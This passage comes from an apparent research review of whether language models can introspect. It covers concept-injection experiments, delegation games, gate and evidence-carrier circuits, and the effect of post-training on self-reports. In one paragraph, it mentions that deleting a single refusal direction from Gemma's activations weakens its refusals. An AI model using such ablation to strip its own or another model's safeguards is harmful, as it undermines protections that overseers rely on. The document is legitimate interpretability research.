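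Singh and colleagues found that some published tests do not require privileged access. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model examples with their group labels, and ask it to label more. A linear probe that saw only the token vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B or better, so success does not require the model to read its own activations. When Singh and colleagues redefined the groups so that the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

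A similar test asked models how strongly they held a remembered fact against a contradictory statement in the prompt, and again took the correct labels from their activations. Gemma-3-27B labelled 48% of cases correctly for the remembered fact. A probe given only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", labelled 57% correctly. The model may have used other clues, but a correct label is not evidence that it did.

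Other tests satisfy privileged access by design, because the experimenter steers the activations directly and asks the model whether anything was injected. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected many real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, they could not reliably tell the first two apart. Their reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to something unusual. The researchers conclude that the original two-way test cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

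### Games that need no self-report

All these tests rely on what models write about themselves, and the models' training text is full of people describing their own minds. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead uses games adapted from research on animals, which can show that they are unsure by declining a difficult trial. To score well, the models have to use what they know about themselves, but they never have to describe it.

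In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. Suppose the model would get 90% of one half of the questions right and 10% of the other half, while the teammate has a 50% chance on every question. Either player alone would get 50% right, but the team could get 70% if the model answered the half it is good at and passed on the rest. To tell the two halves apart, the model needs some signal of its own confidence.

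Ackerman tested 17 models on science questions and obscure facts, and checked whether they tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test. Many did, even after the analysis accounted for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. Where a model's probabilities were available, its earlier uncertainty over the possible answers predicted which questions it kept better than its earlier correctness did, with correlations up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better.

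The signal was of limited use to the models. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its better player alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Many followed misleading clues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

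The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the answer itself. It shows the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing what it had answered. A model that knows what it would have answered can avoid that option. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so Ackerman ran a control in which the message was that the previous answer had been lost. The score is

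$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{control}}}{1 - c_{\text{control}}}$$

where *c* is the proportion of answers that changed. A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game has a lift of 0.5, which is about the best that any model achieved.

A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. For models that provided probabilities, Ackerman checked whether they still did better than chance on questions they had initially got wrong, whether they usually switched to their original second choice, and whether their uncertainty stayed about the same. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini met all three conditions on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

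Self-simulation could produce this result, but so could a simpler pattern learned from training data. Online discussions and chat data contain many exchanges in which someone rejects an answer and gets the next most plausible one. A model that has learned this pattern would lower the probability of its most likely option without representing it as its own earlier answer. Models also changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain to begin with. This is odd if they were simulating themselves, because a model that could do so should most easily avoid the answers it was sure to give.

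Neither game compares a model with an outsider. Another model's uncertainty might predict the delegation decisions equally well, since models tend to find the same questions hard. In the other game, a similar model would usually avoid the same answer. For some models, Ackerman accounted for their estimates of how many educated people would know the answer, which removes part of the effect of shared difficulty. The games show that models can act on information about their likely performance, but not that only they have this information.

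| Test | Sense of self-model it could establish | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-prediction, by Binder and colleagues | Model of own behaviour, with privileged access | M1 resembles itself more than any rival does, and may only be simulating an answer |
| Forecasts after a change in behaviour, by Binder and colleagues | Model of own behaviour that updates without new self-descriptions | The forecast reuses the machinery that produces the answer, without representing it as the model's own |
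| Grammar and word choice, by Song, Mahowald and Hu | Privileged access to own probabilities (none found) | Training in self-prediction might produce an advantage |
| Judging temperature, by Song, Lederman and colleagues | Privileged access to a sampling setting (none found) | The setting is outside the network, and the texts were short |
| Random preference weights, by Plunkett and colleagues | Stored self-description, or a model of the current decision process | Fine-tuning stored the description, and an outsider could infer it from the same choices |
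| Four-task benchmark, by Naphade and colleagues | Model of own behaviour | Similarity between models, and more careful answers to the forecasting question |
| Injected concepts against manipulated prompts, by Singh and colleagues | Model of own processing | Sensitivity to anything unusual |
| Delegate Game, by Ackerman | Model of own processing, in the form of a confidence signal | Signs of difficulty that other models would also detect |
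| Second Chance Game, by Ackerman | Model of own behaviour | A learned habit of giving the next most plausible answer after a rejection |

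## Whether a model can report on its own internal states

Researchers can check a forecast of a model's behaviour by observing the behaviour. A model's report about its internal state is harder to check, because researchers usually don't know what that state is. Concept injection avoids this problem by creating the state. The experimenter adds a known pattern to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects anything.

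### Injecting a concept

The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey records the model's activations just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \tfrac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h(w)$$

In a new conversation, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so in half of the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. In injection trials, the experimenter adds α*v* to the residual stream at one layer from just before this question until the end of the answer. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so its wording doesn't reveal whether there was one.

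Another model grades the answers. An answer succeeds if it is coherent, claims a detection and names the right concept. An answer that mentions bread before claiming a detection fails, because the tested model could have inferred the injection from its own words.

The grading reflects a definition of introspection with four conditions:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
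- This influence runs inside the network, not through text that the model has already written.
- The network represents the fact that it is in this state, and the report draws on that representation.

The last condition excludes some reports that meet the other three. Suppose an experimenter injects "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model starts with the usual "I am thinking about", and the injection makes "love" the most likely next word. The sentence is accurate, but the network may never have represented that it was having this thought.

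Asking a model whether a concept was injected is a harder test, because injecting "bread" does not push the model towards answering "yes". Lindsey treats correct detections as indirect evidence for the fourth condition, but does not claim to have shown that the condition is met. Naming the concept is weaker evidence, because ordinary steering also makes a model talk about it.

### How often models succeed

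Lindsey tested nine Claude models, and the two newest, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, although a false-positive rate of up to 3% could also produce that result. If half of all trials contain an injection, a model with these rates is right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that always answers "no".

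Success depended heavily on where and how strongly Lindsey injected the concept. Opus 4.1 succeeded most often with moderately strong injections about two thirds of the way through the network. Injections in later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting an injection. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to detect. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

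Two teams have repeated the experiment on models with public weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma3-27B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two much larger models on 821 concepts.

| Model | Claimed a detection after an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
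|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B, low strength | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent answers out of their percentages, while Macar and colleagues counted them as failures. At twice the strength in the table, Gemma claimed a detection in about 39% of trials, still without false alarms. All of these models are much less capable than today's best, so the rates may be a poor guide to newer systems.

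### How the network detects an injection

To trace how Gemma detects an injection, Macar and colleagues broke down the output of its MLPs into separate features and found two relevant groups. "Gate" features in later layers push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances and suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

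A toy version shows what such a circuit can and can't do. Let δ be the disturbance, *u<sub>i</sub>* the direction that carrier *i* responds to, and *g* the activity of the gate:

$$c_i = \max(0,\ u_i \cdot \delta), \qquad g = \max\Big(0,\ 5 - \sum_i c_i\Big)$$

Suppose δ has two dimensions and there are four carriers, which respond to right, left, up and down. Injections of (4, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 4) each raise one carrier to 4 and lower the gate from 5 to 1. Because the gate's value is the same in all three cases, a later layer that reads only the gate can detect a disturbance but can't identify which concept the experimenter injected.

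The real gates respond similarly, becoming less active whether the experimenter adds a concept vector or subtracts it. This counts against the simpler theory that some concept vectors just happen to point towards "yes". If that fully explained detection, at most one of the differences *A* − *B* and *B* − *A* could trigger a detection for any two concepts. Both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

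Macar and colleagues also reset the most important gates to the values they take without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates therefore have a large causal effect on the answer but do not fully determine it.

The carriers are much harder to isolate. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and removing the highest-ranked ones changed detection only modestly. Some are specific to a topic, such as a geology feature that responds when the concept is granite. Others normally respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in text. The carriers cover some directions better than others. For example, the model detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none.

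Naming the concept relies mostly on different components than detection does. To study naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the concept most often when the injection was in a late layer, whereas it detected injections best in the middle layers. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

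### What post-training adds, and what it suppresses

The base version of Gemma reported a detection in about 40% of trials with an injection and in 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. OLMo-3.1-32B gained the ability to detect injections only after direct preference optimization (DPO). The base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) both had many false alarms, but after DPO these almost disappeared while some true detections remained.

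Macar and colleagues then retrained the SFT version in different ways. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, so a useless detector scores zero:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of better and worse answers | +14.4 |
| SFT on the better answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preference data shuffled | +0.6 |
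| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative score means the model claimed more detections without an injection than with one. The grading may partly explain this, since strong injections make answers incoherent and the grader counts incoherent answers as "no". The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than the subject of the training data, because preference pairs from any single subject area produced at least a small positive score. Macar and colleagues do not know why training on such pairs has this effect. In the base version of Gemma, the main gate responds much more weakly to injections, and two other leading gates lack the characteristic response.

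Post-training also limits this ability. It teaches models to refuse certain requests and often to deny having thoughts. Researchers can weaken refusals by deleting a single direction from the activations. In Gemma, at the lower strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and correct naming from 4.6% to 24.1%, but it also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

A less disruptive method worked even better. Macar and colleagues trained one constant vector, added at a single layer, to make Gemma answer correctly for 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. They also cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

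Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this suppression inside the network. They converted each layer's activations into word probabilities, a step the network normally performs only after its last layer. In trials where the models answered "no" despite an injection, the middle layers favoured "yes" far more than in trials without an injection. The last layers then reversed this. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its activations contain no sign of the injection.

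### Rival explanations

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", such as whether most spiders have six legs, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 15,000 answers from each model. Among the questions each model normally answered "no", only one showed a clear increase in "yes" answers. For Qwen, it was whether the model had a special interest in fruits.

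Those questions could be much closer to the original prompt. Lederman and Mahowald ran a closer control, which kept the story about an experimenter who acts in half of the trials but changed what the experimenter does. With an injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it affirmed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so some of the effect remains after the control. But part of the detection rate evidently comes from a tendency to accept strange claims in this kind of conversation.

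The researchers also showed the injected model a conversation with another model and asked whether the other model had received an injection. At many layers, the injected model said "yes" as often as when it was asked about itself, and the researchers conclude that reports from those layers may not be introspective. At some early layers, it said "yes" much less often about the other model, which they took as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of the paper. They lost confidence in that reading when equally long prompts about the model itself produced rates just as low, because prompt length could explain most of the gap.

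Another possibility is that the injection makes the model likely to write about bread, and claiming a detection is an easy way to do that. Lindsey therefore changed the question so that a model that detected nothing could write about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Models also probably don't mistake the injected concept for part of the prompt. Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence. The model could often name the concept when asked what word came to mind, and could often repeat the sentence correctly when asked to do that instead.

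Lederman and Mahowald propose that models detect that something is abnormal without knowing what it is, and then guess. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept partly because the grader counted any related word as correct. A model that said "weather" for "lightning" would have been marked correct. Even under this generous rule, models failed to name the concept in most of the cases where they detected an injection, and the grading does not explain why three quarters of the errors were the same word.

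Further experiments separated detection from naming:

- When the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread", correct naming improved more than detection. Without an injection, the odd reply caused no false alarms, so the models were not just reacting to strange text.
- When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate barely changed. For injections from layer 50 onwards, it mentioned the right concept much less often.
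- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer. Correct names came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

The results fit the idea that continued steering eventually pushes the right word into the answer. But for injections at layers 20 to 40, stopping the steering early did not significantly reduce mentions of the concept, so information about the concept must have survived in the cache, whether or not the detector could use it. The toy circuit suggests how both findings could hold, because its gate has the same value for every concept while its carriers vary by concept.

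Singh and colleagues found that models could not reliably tell a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations, which also suggests a general response to something unusual. One source might be surprise. If steering makes a model expect words about bread, the ordinary words of the prompt become less predictable. According to Macar and colleagues, the earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper found that a mechanism of this sort could explain some but not all of the behaviour.

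### Which states a model can put into words

Artificial injections reveal little about which of a model's ordinary states it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations at position *t* affects the final layer at that position and every later one, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

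$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores gives one direction per word. The averaging removes effects specific to one text. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are clearly active. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside them.

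To test whether reports depend on this small part, the researchers split each concept's vector in two. The part made of word directions held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and swapped its choice for another, using one part of the vector at a time. Swapping the word-direction part brought the new item into the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5%, and in none when the researchers held the word directions at their original values.

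They obtained a similar result with injected thoughts, but they started the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, so they tested only naming. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". Naming a concept also depended on a small group of attention heads that copy the word directions from one position to later ones. Switching off these heads, 1% of those in the relevant layers, cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Macar and colleagues found no single head that mattered for detection in Gemma, which also suggests that detection and naming use different parts of the network.

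The researchers selected these directions for their effect on words, so their effect on reports is unsurprising. The model also uses them for reasoning it never writes down, which the selection didn't guarantee. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active although the word never appears. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts.

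Other processing bypasses the word directions. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one made the model call the passage French and name Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The network evidently held information about the language in another form, which it used to continue the text but not to name the language.

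In a second example, the model had to continue a passage with lines of fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters each line has. No numbers appeared among the active word directions while it did this. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and overwriting them made the answer false without affecting the original tracking. So a model can use information that is not currently in a reportable form and convert it when asked, but its report then comes from the converted copy.

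These results show which states are available for report, but a reportable state need not be about the model. "Spider" and "Spanish", for example, concern the text. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the active word directions, the model's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The model apparently uses the same representations to describe itself or anyone else.

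### A self-model or a warning light

The injection detector is a model of the network's own processing, but only in a minimal sense. The gates' activity depends on whether something has disturbed the network, and the model's answer depends on that activity. A correct answer also reflects privileged access, because the prompt gives no sign of the injection.

The detector responds to many kinds of disturbance, but it misses many others and gives little information about the cause. What the gates represent is also unclear. Many of them are normally active just before a text answers a question with "no", so they might represent "the answer is no" rather than "my activations are normal". If so, suppressing them should also produce false answers to other questions, and Qwen's claims about having hands suggest that something like this happens in part. The controls show that this isn't the whole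 explanation, but the remaining effect is much smaller than the headline detection rates suggest.

It is also unclear what the detector is for. No model encounters concept injection during ordinary training, so the circuit must have developed for some other purpose, and researchers have not yet shown that it reports on any naturally occurring state. Llama's representation of surprise is better evidence here because it works on ordinary text and affects the next prediction, but it may describe the text more than the model. We therefore have evidence of narrow mechanisms that each track one aspect of processing, but little evidence of a general self-model that would let a model answer questions about any of its states.

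Training on ordinary text prediction did not produce reliable reports in any base model these researchers tested. SFT, which also trains a model to predict text, was not enough either. A base model might still contain the necessary information but not use it in its answers, since predicting text about injected thoughts does not require it to match its answer to its own activations.

The prediction objective doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning to report on its internal states. Gemma's constant vector came from training on sentences that correctly stated whether there was an injection. Macar and colleagues also cite Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy, including on concepts absent from the training. In both cases, the correct next words depended on the model's internal state, which is almost never true of text that people wrote before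 the model existed.
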